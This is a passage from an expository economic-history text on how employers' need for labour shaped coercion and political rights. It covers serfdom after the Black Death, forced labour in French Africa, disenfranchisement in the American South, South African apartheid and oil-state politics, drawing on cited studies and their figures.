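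In 1493, peasants in Poland could still legally leave their lords once they had settled their accounts, but by the end of the sixteenth century they were serfs. Lords in Bohemia and eastern Germany also tightened their hold on peasants during roughly the same period and the following century.

This comparison is imperfect. Serfdom in the east tightened more than a century after the plague. The plague may also have killed fewer people in parts of Poland and Bohemia, and later wars emptied villages there too. Catalonia was one exception in the west. Lords there tightened serfdom after the plague, and it took two peasant wars and a royal ruling in 1486 to free most of their serfs.

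Domar's theory predicts that serfdom would return to England when land became plentiful again, and Domar conceded that the theory was "of little value" there. He wondered whether landlords had switched to sheep, which need few workers, but English wool exports fell by 27 per cent between 1350 and 1400. He fell back on a political explanation, that landowners could not unite behind a tougher law because lords who had lost most of their peasants wanted other lords' peasants to be free to move, while lords who had lost few did not.

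The historian Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that the balance of power between lords and peasants, rather than population, explained why similar losses had opposite results. Many western villages had spent generations fighting their lords over rents and common land, and had their own officers and customs. East of the Elbe, lords' agents had founded many villages, and peasants had less experience of acting together.

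Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that towns and trade explain the difference between west and east. Runaways in the west could go to towns, which were fewer and weaker in the east. Western Europe was also buying eastern grain, which made an eastern serf's work more valuable. This explanation fits the last column of the table, but they offer it as plausible and don't test it.

Whether peasants kept their freedom seems to have depended more on whom the ruler relied on than on how strong the state was. Peasants lost their freedom both in Poland, where the king was weak, and in Russia, where the tsar was strong. Brenner thought that French kings, who taxed peasants directly, had a reason to stop lords from taking everything first. The tsar needed landholding soldiers, and the elector of Brandenburg needed money that his nobles could grant, so the two rulers gave these soldiers and nobles power over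 peasants.

Klein and Ogilvie's *Was Domar Right?* examines 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757. Lords coerced peasants more where there was more land for each worker, although the effect weakened as land became more plentiful. This supports Domar's argument that scarce labour encourages coercion, in a society where lords already had the power to coerce. It can't explain why Bohemian lords had that power in 1757 when English lords had lost it.

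### Forced labour as a tax in French Africa

Much of sub-Saharan Africa also had plenty of land and few people. Colonial governments wanted roads and railways, but people who could farm for themselves would not take hard, dangerous jobs for low wages, so the governments made them work. In the 1920s and early 1930s, France recruited about 127,000 workers, most of them by force, for a railway from Brazzaville to the Atlantic. More than 14,000 of them died.

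The French also demanded unpaid work as a tax. From 1912, healthy men in French West Africa had to work a set number of days each year on public works, mostly roads. Van Waijenburg (2015), in *Financing the African Colonial State*, estimated what it would have cost to hire them. She assumed a fifth of the population had to work, and multiplied that number by the official number of days required and the ordinary daily wage. In a colony of a million people, for example, 200,000 men working ten days each at one franc a day would be worth 2 million francs. If the government's cash budget were 4 million francs, the labour tax would add the equivalent of another 50 per cent.

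Her results for five of the colonies show how much this varied:

| Value of unpaid labour as a share of the cash budget | 1913 or 1915 | 1929 | 1934 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oubangui-Chari (now the Central African Republic) | 142% | 16% | 41% |
| Chad | 97% | 29% | 51% |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 50% | 11% | 21% |
| Dahomey (now Benin) | 21% | 18% | 47% |
| Madagascar | 12% | 11% | 14% |

In the 11 colonies with figures for 1913 or 1915, the median was 42 per cent. Van Waijenburg concludes that labour was the most important part of early colonial revenue in most places. That may be right, since the cash came from several taxes and labour could have been worth more than any one of them, but labour was worth more than all the cash combined only in Oubangui-Chari.

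Van Waijenburg regards her estimates as a lower bound. Some men deserted, which would make the estimates too high, but officials often kept people working far longer than the rules allowed. A report from the mid-1930s described 30 to 40 days' work a year in West Africa, when the official average was about eight. In 1914 an official in Côte d'Ivoire admitted that some men had worked on the roads for months while their fields went untended and famine spread.

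These men contributed a large part of the state's resources but gained almost no say in government. If they refused, officials could punish them without trial under the same legal code that governed rural soldiers. Local chiefs did most of the recruiting. The government paid them for it and could dismiss them if they failed. Some people escaped by moving to the Gold Coast, the neighbouring British colony, where they could earn better wages.

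Labour's share of total revenue fell as cash revenue grew, but it rose again in nine of the 15 colonies between 1929 and 1934. Forced labour was not certain to end while it remained a cheap way to make up for missing revenue. The International Labour Organization, which sets labour standards, adopted a treaty against it in 1930, but France did not ratify the treaty until 1937 and continued to evade it. By 1946 France still wanted roads and crops from Africa, but a few Africans could now vote in its parliament. That year parliament finally abolished forced labour in the colonies, on a proposal from Félix Houphouët-Boigny, whom voters in Côte d'Ivoire had elected the year before.

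### Landowners and democracy

Employers who rely on cheap labour also have a reason to keep workers from voting, since workers might vote to raise wages, end restrictions on movement or divide up estates. In *Landowners and Democracy*, Albertus (2017) tested this with data from 1930 to the early 2000s. He measured the share of each country's families who worked in farming without secure land of their own, which ranged from 0.1 per cent in the United States in the early 2000s to 73 per cent in Iraq in the early 1950s.

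Before 1974, democracies with more of these families were more likely to collapse. Across the whole period, a rise of about 30 percentage points in their share went with a fall of about 9 points in the share of adults who could vote. The measure includes tenants and sharecroppers who weren't forced to work, so it shows how many people depended on landowners rather than how many were coerced.

After 1974 the link with democratic collapse disappeared. Countries with more landless farm families became slightly more likely to turn democratic, although that result is statistically weak. Albertus thinks landowners had become afraid of dictators. Military and communist governments had seized estates in many countries, and rural rebellions were making repression harder. The old link with collapse faded where neighbouring countries had recently redistributed land, and the new link with democracy was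 strongest during civil conflict. Landowners' ability to move money abroad made no clear difference.

Landowners seem to have accepted democracy on terms that protected them. Democracies with more landless farm families more often kept a constitution written under a dictatorship, were less likely to elect local governments, and gave property stronger legal protection. A threat to the landowners' estates brought about even this partial change, while their need for workers stayed the same.

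### Soviet workers who could not quit

Workers can be coerced even in an industrial economy. Soviet industry grew so fast in the early 1930s that managers competed for workers, who constantly changed jobs in search of better food, housing and pay. In a market economy this would have given them considerable leverage, but the Soviet government was in effect the only employer, and it closed off their alternatives. From 1932 it denied most collective farmers the internal passports they needed to move to a city. In June 1940, as it prepared for war, it made leaving a job without permission a crime punishable by prison. Courts convicted millions of people under this and related rules before the government repealed them in 1956.

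About 18 million people passed through the prison camps and labour colonies of the Gulag between 1930 and 1953, and at least 1.5 million died there. Prisoners mined gold in Kolyma and coal in Vorkuta, where few free workers would go without very high pay. The need for labour explains only part of the system, since Stalin imprisoned many people for political reasons and the camps wasted much of the prisoners' work. Within weeks of his death in 1953, his successors began releasing more than a million prisoners. Strikes at Norilsk and Vorkuta that summer won the remaining prisoners some concessions, such as shorter hours, before troops crushed the strikes.

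### When employers bargain and when they use force

Employers who needed workers bargained with them mainly where workers could reach another employer and employers could not agree to stop competing for them. English lords passed laws against higher wages, then broke those laws to attract one another's peasants. Force has been more common where one employer controlled all the jobs, as in the Soviet Union, or where employers controlled the law, as they largely did in the American South and South Africa. Workers who act together can make employers bargain instead of using force, but soldiers still obeyed orders to put down the English rebels of 1381 and the strikers at Vorkuta.

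Coercion also depends on the kind of work. The economist Stefano Fenoaltea argued in 1984 that slavery suits tasks that need effort more than tasks that need care. An overseer can count sacks of grain, but he can't easily tell whether a craftsman has done his best. Acemoglu and Wolitzky add that coerced workers have a reason to avoid learning skills that would make them more valuable to their current master, because he would then coerce them more. But skill does not fully protect workers from coercion. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and his team developed a successful bomber while they were Soviet prisoners, though the government gave them better food than ordinary prisoners and the hope of release.

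Employers can also stop using force because they need workers less. Domar reasoned that a lord frees a serf only when a free man's extra output is worth more than his extra cost. Suppose a free man produces 20 coins more a year than a serf. If his wage is 50 coins more than a serf's keep, the lord keeps the serf. If the population grows until people will work for only 10 coins more than a serf's keep, the lord does better to hire free men. The former serfs can now leave, but land has become scarce and other lords pay no better.

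## Workers without votes in the American South and South Africa

Slavery in the American South ended in 1865 because the planters lost a war, not because hired labour had become cheaper. The planters still owned the land and needed people to pick their cotton. For most of the next hundred years, they relied on Black workers who could not vote. South Africa's mines and farms relied on Black workers in much the same position until the 1990s.

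### How planters kept control after slavery

Black men in the South gained the vote in 1867, while the US army occupied the region. Naidu (2012), in *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South*, reports that more than three quarters of those eligible in South Carolina voted in 1876. Black legislators had held 74 of the 128 seats in one of the state's first legislatures after the war. The Republican governments they supported set up public schools and taxed property to pay for them.

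Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions*, explain how landowners could lose legal power and still get their way. In their model, landowners and workers compete in every period over whether employers must pay competitive wages or can hold wages down. The landowners win if

*φZ* ≥ *ω* + *η*.

*Z* is what they spend on influence, including lobbying, bribes and armed gangs, and *φ* is how much power each unit of spending buys. The workers' strength, *ω*, varies unpredictably, and *η* is the extra power that democracy gives them.

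In the simplest version of the model, if each unit of spending buys one unit of power and democracy gives workers an extra 30, landowners who used to spend 50 will spend 80, leaving their chance of winning unchanged. Landowners are few enough to organise easily, and those who depend on cheap labour spend more to control politics because they gain more from low wages.

Acemoglu and Robinson regard this exact cancellation as a special case. In another version, which they call captured democracy, elections survive but landowners usually get the labour laws they want.

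They use the South to illustrate the model rather than to test it. In 1865 Alabama passed a vagrancy law and a law against "enticing" workers away from their employers. Planters used the terror of the Ku Klux Klan, a white supremacist organisation, to keep Black workers on the plantations. President Andrew Johnson blocked a plan to give freed slaves 40 acres each, so most had to work on someone else's land, often as sharecroppers who paid the landlord with part of the crop. In five Alabama counties, 18 of the 25 largest landowners in 1870 came from families in the planter elite of 1860.

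Planters' need for workers did not lead them to invest in schools. By 1900 all but two states outside the South had made schooling compulsory, but in the South only Kentucky had. Cotton picking required little education, and educated workers were more likely to leave. The system suited the planters but was bad for the region, where income per person stayed at about half the national average until the 1940s.

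### What happened when Black men lost the vote

After the last federal troops withdrew in 1877, white Democrats used violence and fraud to control elections, but Black candidates still won some of them. Between 1870 and 1910, eleven Southern states added legal barriers to voting. A poll tax was usually no more than $2, but some states required payment six to nine months before an election, or for every year a person had missed. Georgia's literacy test required people to read and write any paragraph of the state or federal constitution. Some states exempted many white people through "grandfather clauses".

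Naidu estimated the effects by comparing, from 1870 to 1920, neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border. These counties had similar land and job markets but different voting laws. The table gives the estimated effect of one more poll tax or literacy test.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Turnout in presidential elections | Down 8–12% |
| Turnout in elections for governor | Down 20–22% |
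| Teachers per child in Black schools | Down 10–23% |
| Teachers per child in white schools | No clear change |
| Farm value per acre | Up about 3.5% |
| Black population | Down about 4% |

Farms became more valuable even though workers left and output did not clearly rise, which suggests that landowners' costs had fallen. Naidu uses a model of the local economy to calculate that Black workers lost the equivalent of at least 15 per cent of their annual income and landowners gained 12 per cent.

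The results for turnout and schools are more reliable because they were similar when Naidu used every Southern county, while the effects on land values and population were not. Comparing neighbouring counties would also exaggerate the loss of population if some people moved just across the border.

People without votes could still move away, and some officials worried that they would. In 1910 North Carolina's school superintendent warned that taking away more of Black children's schooling would drive families out of the state and cause "a complication of the labor problem". The economic historian Robert Margo found that the risk of losing workers led some Southern districts to keep providing schools for Black children. However, planters' need for labour did not make up for the loss of the vote.

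### Protection in exchange for loyalty

Alston and Ferrie (1999) argue in *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State* that planters also rewarded loyal workers. A planter might lend a tenant money, pay for a doctor, support him in old age and speak for him in court. Most importantly, the planter could protect him from violence. In return, the planter got a dependable worker he didn't have to watch closely or replace every year.

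Black tenants needed planters' protection because the law gave them so little. Planters therefore had a reason to oppose civil rights and federal welfare, which would have made that protection less valuable.

Planters in Georgia had often kept workers out of prison by testifying for them, settling thefts privately or paying their fines. A worker whose fine a planter had paid then had to work for him, under a form of forced labour known as peonage. *The Political Economy of Incarceration in the Cotton South, 1910–1925* (Muller and Schrage, 2021) examines what happened to this protection when the boll weevil, a beetle that destroys cotton, spread across the state from 1915 and planters needed fewer workers.

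The beetle's arrival increased Black prison admissions for property crimes by more than a third. Neither Black admissions for homicide nor white admissions clearly changed. Muller and Schrage cannot tell how much of the increase came from hungry people stealing more and how much from planters no longer protecting them. Either way, Black workers were worse off once planters needed them less, as the dependence claim predicts.

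But white violence also fell. Feigenbaum, Mazumder and Smith (2020), in *When Coercive Economies Fail*, found that counties hit harder by the boll weevil had fewer lynchings, less Klan activity and more non-white people registered to vote. They attribute this to Black people moving away, which gave employers a reason to be less brutal to those who stayed. Political competition did not increase, though, and Southern members of Congress became even less supportive of civil rights.

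These findings are compatible because planters had used both protection and terror to keep workers, and they had less reason to use either when the cotton failed.

### Keeping federal welfare out

Southern Democrats rarely lost elections, so they built up seniority in Congress and chaired many of its most powerful committees. In *Labor Costs, Paternalism, and Loyalty in Southern Agriculture*, Alston and Ferrie (1985) argue that Southern legislators used this power in the 1930s to resist welfare programmes that would have made farm workers less dependent on landlords.

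The Social Security Act of 1935 is a weaker example than it first appears. Its old-age insurance left out farm and domestic workers, who made up 65 per cent of Black workers and 27 per cent of white ones. DeWitt (2010), in *The Decision to Exclude Agricultural and Domestic Workers*, attributes the exclusion to Treasury officials who thought it would be impossible to collect payroll taxes from these workers. DeWitt, a historian at the Social Security Administration, found no evidence that Southern members of Congress had proposed it.

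Southern members did object to a separate programme in the same law, which paid poor old people immediately. They did not want the federal government to set the level of payments or withhold aid from states that discriminated. This fits Alston and Ferrie's argument better, since immediate cash could free a family from its landlord, unlike a pension decades later.

The Farm Security Administration, a federal agency, posed a more direct threat to planters because it lent money to tenants and pressed for fairer contracts. In 1943, Southern planters and their allies in Congress sharply cut its most threatening programmes. The historian J. Morgan Kousser, reviewing Alston and Ferrie's book for the Independent Institute, thinks the agency is better evidence for their argument than Social Security is. But he points out that nobody knows how many workers received planters' benefits or how generous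 they were. If the benefits were rare or small, planters may simply have wanted to keep wages low.

### The mechanical cotton picker and civil rights

Alston and Ferrie argue that planters stopped fighting federal welfare once machines could pick cotton, because they no longer needed so many loyal workers. The dates only partly fit this argument. *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* (Heinicke and Grove 2008) reports that the share of cotton picked by machine passed a tenth in Mississippi in 1953, in Georgia in 1960 and in Alabama in 1961. Kousser notes that Congress had already extended Social Security to farm workers in 1950, 1954 and 1956.

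The civil rights movement also began too early for the mechanical cotton picker to explain it. When Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, began boycotting the city's segregated buses in December 1955, people still picked nearly all of the state's cotton by hand. Machines better explain why planters' resistance was weaker by 1964, when Congress banned segregation in public places, and by 1965, when it passed the Voting Rights Act.

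Black farm workers in the American South were indispensable for generations without being able to vote, and they won the vote back as planters stopped needing them. This fits poorly with the claim that people get rights because others need their work. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, landowners who gain less from cheap labour have less reason to pay for control of politics, which could explain the timing.

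Workers remained vulnerable as planters came to need fewer of them. In 1962 a Mississippi plantation owner evicted Fannie Lou Hamer, who had worked there for 18 years, after she tried to register to vote. In 1967 senators visiting the Mississippi Delta found hungry children in families that had lost their farm work to machines and weedkillers, even though these families now had a better chance of voting.

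### Migration, protest and federal power

Black Southerners gained political power partly by leaving the South. Between 1940 and 1970, more than 4 million moved to the North and West, where they could vote. *Racial Diversity and Racial Policy Preferences* (Calderon, Fouka and Tabellini, 2021) estimates that a rise of 1 percentage point in the Black share of a county's population raised the Democratic vote share in congressional elections by 1.8 points. The migrants' own votes were too few to account for this increase, so some existing residents must also have switched to the Democrats.

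Members of Congress from places that received more Black migrants became more likely to sign petitions to force civil rights bills to a vote. Migration also led to more civil rights demonstrations, but only where demand for labour was strong. Calderon and colleagues suggest that white trade unionists were more willing to join Black workers when jobs were plentiful. Black migrants thus gained influence where employers needed their labour and the law let them vote.

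In the South, protesters often had more leverage as customers than as workers. Most of Montgomery's bus passengers were Black, and the bus company lost much of its income during the year-long boycott. The city desegregated its buses only after the Supreme Court ruled against it. In Birmingham in 1963, merchants agreed to desegregate their shops after a boycott and weeks of demonstrations, during which police turned dogs and fire hoses on children.

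Congress passed the Voting Rights Act over the opposition of most white Southern politicians. By Kousser's figures, nearly 40 per cent of Black adults in the South had registered before the Act, but only about 7 per cent had in Mississippi. The Act suspended literacy tests and let the federal government send its own officials to register voters. Within about two years, Mississippi's figure had reached nearly 60 per cent.

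### Cheap labour for South Africa's mines

Prospectors found gold near what became Johannesburg in 1886. The ore was deep and low-grade, and mine owners could not raise the price of gold, so their profits depended heavily on low wages. They recruited Black workers through joint agencies to avoid bidding against one another. When too few came after the war of 1899–1902, the owners brought in more than 60,000 Chinese workers on fixed contracts. Francis Wilson's *Labour in the South African Gold Mines* (1972) found that Black miners' real wages were no higher in 1969 than in 1911.

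The South African government helped employers by limiting Africans' alternatives to wage work. The Land Act of 1913 stopped Africans from buying or renting land outside reserves that covered about 7 per cent of the country, later raised to about 13 per cent. Many families could not grow enough there to live on, so men left to work in the mines for months at a time. They lived in guarded hostels and had to go home when their contracts ended.

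Pass laws controlled where Africans could live and work. From 1952, most needed permission to stay in a town for more than 72 hours, unless they had been born there or had worked there for many years. The authorities prosecuted more than 17 million people under these laws between 1916 and the mid-1980s. In 1936, Parliament removed African men in the Cape Province from the ordinary voters' roll. Around 1970, the government spent more than 15 times as much on each white pupil as on each African pupil.

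South Africa's job colour bar reserved skilled work for white people, which raised employers' costs. In 1922 mine owners tried to give some white miners' jobs to Black workers, who were paid less. White miners went on strike and took up arms. The army crushed the revolt, and about 200 people died. But white miners could vote, and two years later they helped to elect a government that strengthened the colour bar. When more than 70,000 Black miners struck for higher pay in 1946, police drove them back to work within a week. The mines needed their labour too, but they could not vote, so they had no way to reverse the defeat at an election.

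### Did apartheid help employers?

The National Party won the 1948 election, in which most voters were white, and expanded segregation into apartheid. The sociologist Harold Wolpe argued in *Capitalism and Cheap Labour-Power in South Africa* (1972) that this system served employers. A migrant worker's family grew some of its own food in the reserves and cared for him when he was sick or old, so an employer could pay him less than it cost to support a family.

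Suppose a family needs 100 coins' worth of goods a year and its plot provides 40, so an employer can pay as little as 60. If overcrowding ruins the soil and the plot provides only 15, the family needs a wage of 85. Wolpe argued that the reserves declined in this way, and that apartheid added the force needed to keep wages down when workers could no longer live on them.

Merle Lipton argued in *Capitalism and Apartheid* (1985) that employers' interests differed by industry. Farmers gained from laws that kept workers from leaving for the towns. Mine owners wanted cheap migrants but disliked the colour bar. Manufacturers and shopkeepers increasingly wanted skilled workers who stayed in their jobs, and customers with money to spend. Apartheid therefore cost them more as the economy developed.

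Wolpe's argument explains the migrant system well, but it does not explain why the government kept a colour bar that employers disliked, whereas white workers' votes do. Lipton's argument accounts for business criticism of apartheid in the 1970s and 1980s, but not for why apartheid became harsher for decades after manufacturing overtook mining as a share of the economy in the 1940s. Manufacturers could tolerate apartheid while the economy grew by nearly 6 per cent a year, as it did in the 1960s.

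The South African government treated people even worse when no employer wanted their work. Between 1960 and 1983 it forcibly moved about 3.5 million people, many of them to the reserves. Official instructions from 1967 listed old people, people unfit for work and women with dependent children among those to be sent there. African workers whom employers needed could at least get permission to stay in town.

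### From the Durban strikes to legal unions

In January 1973 workers at a brick factory in Durban stopped work and demanded higher pay. By the end of March nearly 100,000 workers in and around the city had gone on strike, although almost all strikes by Africans were illegal. Many refused to choose leaders, because the police would have arrested anyone they chose. Employers couldn't easily dismiss so many people at once, and most strikers won small pay rises.

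The mines also soon lost some of the foreign workers they had used in place of South Africans. In 1973, about four in five of their Black workers came from other countries. Malawi stopped recruitment the next year, and Mozambique became independent under a hostile government in 1975. The mines had to attract more South Africans, and Black miners' real wages more than doubled in the first half of the decade. A sharp rise in the gold price made the higher wages much easier to afford.

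A government commission led by the lawyer Nic Wiehahn recommended in 1979 that African workers be allowed to join registered unions. The government accepted, partly because it hoped to control unions that already existed, but legal recognition gave them more room to organise. In 1985 many of them formed the Congress of South African Trade Unions, with nearly half a million members, and in May 1986 about 1.5 million workers stayed at home in a one-day protest.

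Elisabeth Wood argues in *Forging Democracy from Below* (2000) that years of strikes and protests changed what economic elites wanted. For example, a business might earn 100 under apartheid in quiet times and expect to earn 80 under a democracy that taxed it more. It would still prefer apartheid if unrest cut its income to 90, but it would do better to accept democracy if unrest cut its income to 70, as long as it could expect to keep its property.

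Investment in South Africa fell from more than a quarter of national income in the early 1980s to well under a fifth by the early 1990s. In September 1985 the chairman of Anglo American, the country's largest mining company, led a group of businessmen to Zambia to meet the African National Congress (ANC), the banned liberation movement. The later constitution protected property rights, which fits the bargain Wood describes.

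Even then, strikes could fail. In 1987 around 300,000 miners stopped work for three weeks, but the companies dismissed about 50,000 of them and the union went back without the pay rise it wanted. Miners were easier to replace than skilled factory workers because many unemployed people were ready to take mining jobs. The white share of the population also fell from about 19 per cent in 1960 to about 13 per cent in 1990, which left relatively fewer white people to fill skilled jobs.

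### Sanctions, guerrillas and the end of the Cold War

Foreign pressure also reduced the value of keeping apartheid. In 1985 Chase Manhattan, an American bank, refused to renew its loans to South African borrowers. Other banks followed, and South Africa had to suspend some debt repayments. The US Congress imposed trade and investment sanctions in 1986. The banks acted during a revolt in the Black townships, so the financial crisis resulted partly from protest inside the country. It is therefore hard to say how much sanctions would have achieved on their own.

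The ANC's guerrillas attacked power stations, fuel plants and police stations, but never came close to defeating the army. Their attacks probably mattered more because they inspired supporters and raised the cost of security.

The end of the Cold War helps explain the timing of the change. The government had long presented the ANC as a tool of the Soviet Union. After communist governments fell across eastern Europe in 1989, that threat looked much smaller, and President F. W. de Klerk legalised the ANC in February 1990. The need to negotiate arose earlier, because strikes, township revolts and a shrinking supply of foreign money had already made it expensive to go on as before.

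### How much leverage the workers had

The table applies the four conditions for leverage to workers in both countries. Employers' need was the one they met most easily.

| Workers | Needed | Able to refuse together | Costly to force | Hard to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern field workers, about 1910 | Yes | Rarely | No | Partly |
| Southern field workers, about 1965 | Less each year | Sometimes | More than before | No |
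| South African miners, about 1946 | Yes | Briefly | No | No |
| South African factory workers, about 1985 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often |

South Africa's factory workers came closest to meeting all four, and they helped to end white rule. This supports the dependence claim better than anything in the Southern case, where field workers won the vote back after losing much of their economic importance. The Southern workers succeeded largely because they had allies in a national government that could overrule their state governments. Black South Africans had no higher government to turn to, so they had to make the country much harder to run.

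The South African settlement also gave the vote to unemployed people, who could not strike. Millions of them could vote alongside union members in April 1994, at the first election open to all adults. The government introduced a monthly child support grant in 1998, and by the early 2020s it was paying the grant for about 13 million children, even though about a third of the workforce had no job.

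## Oil states and the resource curse

South Africa's government pays for its child support grants mainly with taxes on people who work and shop. An oil-rich government can pay for grants, schools and soldiers even if few of its citizens work, because the money comes from foreigners who buy the oil.

### States that live on rent

A barrel of oil from Saudi Arabia's best fields costs only a few dollars to produce and usually sells for many times that. Economists call most of the difference rent, meaning income from owning something scarce. Beblawi (1987) notes that the term implies no criticism, although economists, like religious moralists before them, have long distrusted unearned income.

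In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the phrase "rentier state" its modern meaning, a state that receives substantial rents from foreign individuals, companies or governments. These rents can include canal fees and pipeline charges as well as oil money. Most of Mahdavy's essay was about Iran's economy, but Smith and Waldner point out in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021) that he ended it by observing that a government that does not have to tax its citizens is largely independent of them and has money to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents.

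Beblawi added that in a rentier state only a few people help generate the rent, while most only distribute or spend it. In the same 1987 book, Giacomo Luciani contrasted states that tax what their people produce with states that mainly hand out money from elsewhere. The second kind of state can largely ignore how productive its people are. Other writers summed up the theory as "no representation without taxation".

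Even an oil state depends heavily on the few people who run its wells and refineries. In the autumn of 1978, strikes by tens of thousands of Iranian oil workers cut production from nearly 6 million barrels a day to less than a third of that, and helped bring down the Shah. Venezuelan oil workers struck against President Hugo Chávez in the winter of 2002–03, but he dismissed about 18,000 of them, replaced enough to restart production, and stayed in power.

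### Four ways oil could protect a ruler

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested several explanations of how oil might prevent democracy, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He first estimated how strongly oil exports were associated with less democracy, then added a measure of each explanation to the model. If oil hindered democracy by keeping taxes low, for example, accounting for taxes should have reduced the estimated effect of oil.

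The best-known explanation is that oil governments tax their people less, and that people who are taxed less demand less say in government. There is good evidence for the first part. Masi, Savoia and Sen (2024), in *Is there a fiscal resource curse?*, cite a study in which each extra percentage point of national income that a government received from oil and gas reduced its other domestic revenue by 0.19 points. They also cite research on American states, which collected 25 cents less from other sources for every extra dollar of resource revenue.

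The second part is less certain. Accounting for taxes reduced Ross's estimate of the effect of oil by 17 per cent, but taxes predicted more democracy after one year and not after two or three. Ross also quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had ever led to pressure for democracy, although they had caused revolts. Saudi Arabia introduced a value-added tax of 5 per cent in 2018 and tripled it in 2020, and Saudis still cannot elect a national parliament. That is only weak evidence against the theory, since people notice taxes least when they are hidden in prices.

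Governments can also use oil money to buy support. If they do, those with more to spend should face less pressure for democracy, and they should spend most when they are afraid. In early 2011, as uprisings spread across the Arab world, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, public sector pay, jobs and other benefits. Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, then worth about $3,500, and free basic food for more than a year. In Ross's data, higher government spending was associated with less democracy, but accounting for spending reduced the effect of oil by only 7 per cent.

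*Taxes in the Time of Revolution* tested whether oil-funded benefits change people's opinion of their government, using an online survey of 5,968 Algerians during the mass protests of 2019. Respondents reported what they spent on subsidised fuel and taxed goods, and some were then shown how much more they would pay in neighbouring Tunisia, which has little oil. Seeing the comparison improved their opinion of the government. But Algerians had been receiving these benefits for years, and their protests had still forced the president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika, to resign that April.

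A government can spend oil money on repression. Ross found that oil exporters spent more on their armed forces, although their forces were not clearly larger. Ethnic tensions did not explain the extra spending. Accounting for military spending reduced the effect of oil by 6 per cent. Bahrain shows that a ruler may need few of his own people to carry out repression. Its security forces recruited many Sunni Muslims from Pakistan, Jordan and other countries, while mostly keeping out the country's Shia majority. In 2011 these forces crushed an uprising with the help of troops from Saudi Arabia and police from the United Arab Emirates.

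The last explanation is that oil weakens the groups that might demand power, such as unions, business associations and parties. Ross had no direct measure of such groups, so he used the size of the government relative to the economy, on the assumption that a bigger government leaves them less room. Accounting for government size did not change the effect of oil. He also considered whether oil makes countries rich without moving people into skilled jobs, where they would gain bargaining power. This is probably the closest of his explanations to the idea that workers win rights because the economy needs them.

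Each of these percentages comes from a separate model, so adding them up is not really correct. Even added together, they would leave about 70 per cent of the link between oil and dictatorship unexplained.

Kuwait's merchants are a clearer example of a group losing influence. Before oil, Kuwait's rulers relied on them for customs duties and loans. In 1938 leading merchants pressed the ruler into accepting an elected council, though he dissolved it within months. Jill Crystal argues in *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990) that because of oil, the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar then no longer needed the merchants' money. The merchants largely gave up their claim to a share in decisions, and in return the rulers protected their businesses and helped them get richer.

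### Does oil make countries less democratic?

Ross found that states relying more on oil exports became less democratic on a scale from 0 to 10. His model allowed oil to have two opposite effects, because oil also makes a country richer, and richer countries tend to be more democratic. The change in a country's score over five years was roughly

−0.0346 × *oil* + 0.922 × ln(*new income* ÷ *old income*),

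where *oil* is the rise in oil exports as a percentage of national income, and ln is the natural logarithm.

In one of Ross's examples, a country of 20 million people with an average income of $1,720 finds an oil field that produces $10 billion of exports a year. Oil then makes up about 22.5 per cent of national income, which lowers the score by 0.78. Income rises by 29 per cent, which adds back 0.24, so the country loses 0.54 points overall. A country that starts with an average income of $8,000 loses only 0.16 points from the same field.

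In *No Representation without Taxation?* (2005), the political scientist Michael Herb argued that researchers should compare an oil state with the same state without oil. A model that holds income constant in effect compares Kuwait with other rich countries, most of which are democracies. But without oil, Kuwait might have been as poor as Yemen, which is not a democracy either. Herb estimated what each country's income would be without its rents and found no consistent sign that oil made countries less democratic overall. Ross's example also allows for the benefits of higher income but still shows a loss, so the result depends heavily on how researchers estimate income without oil.

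A bigger problem, which Ross reported in a footnote, was that oil no longer had a clear effect when he compared each country only with itself over time. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made this kind of comparison the basis of *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Comparing Saudi Arabia with Sweden can mislead, because the two countries differed in many ways before either had oil wealth. Weak governments may also come to rely on oil because they are bad at collecting taxes. Haber and Menaldo used data going back to 1800 and looked closely at 53 countries that relied on natural resources. Greater resource wealth went with less democracy in only eight of them and with more democracy in 19, while the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

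Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and argued that evidence from these 53 countries alone could not settle the question. For example, an oil country whose democracy score rises from 20 to 30 has become more democratic, but if the scores of similar countries without oil rise from 20 to 60, it has fallen 30 points behind them.

Haber and Menaldo's broader models included countries without oil, but they assumed that oil's effect had stayed the same for two centuries. No country produced as much as $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the oil or forced the companies to accept new contracts. Andersen and Ross cite one estimate that governments' share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

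Oil producers and other countries began to differ soon afterwards. The table shows the chance that a dictatorship became a democracy in a given year. Oil income is in 2007 dollars.

| Oil income per person | 1940–1980 | 1981–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100 | 1.67% | 3.70% |
| Over $100 | 1.74% | 1.56% |
| Over $500 | 1.90% | 0.74% |

At the later rates, a dictatorship with little or no oil would have a 53 per cent chance of becoming a democracy within 20 years, compared with 14 per cent for one with more than $500 of oil per person. Most of the gap opened because dictatorships with little or no oil became much more likely to democratise. Among oil producers, only the biggest became less likely to do so.

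Andersen and Ross also found the change after 1980 when they compared each country with itself over time and accounted for income, civil war and democratic trends in each region. Its size depends heavily on when they assume it began. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's score over five years by about 1 point out of 100 if the change began in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. They say they cannot prove that nationalisation was the cause. Their method removes the effects of fixed differences between countries, but not if those differences began to matter only in the 1980s. For instance, Poland and Hungary became democracies when the Soviet Union stopped propping up their governments, which had little to do with their lack of oil.

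Researchers have also disagreed because they measured oil in different ways. Suppose two countries each produce $1,000 of oil per person, but the rest of the economy produces $19,000 per person in the first and $1,000 in the second. Oil makes up 5 per cent of income in the first and 50 per cent in the second. If bad government has kept the second country poor, researchers who use these percentages will wrongly blame oil for the bad government. Ross used a measure of this kind in his first study, but his later study with Andersen used oil income per person, which largely avoids the problem.

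### Oil discoveries and the survival of dictators

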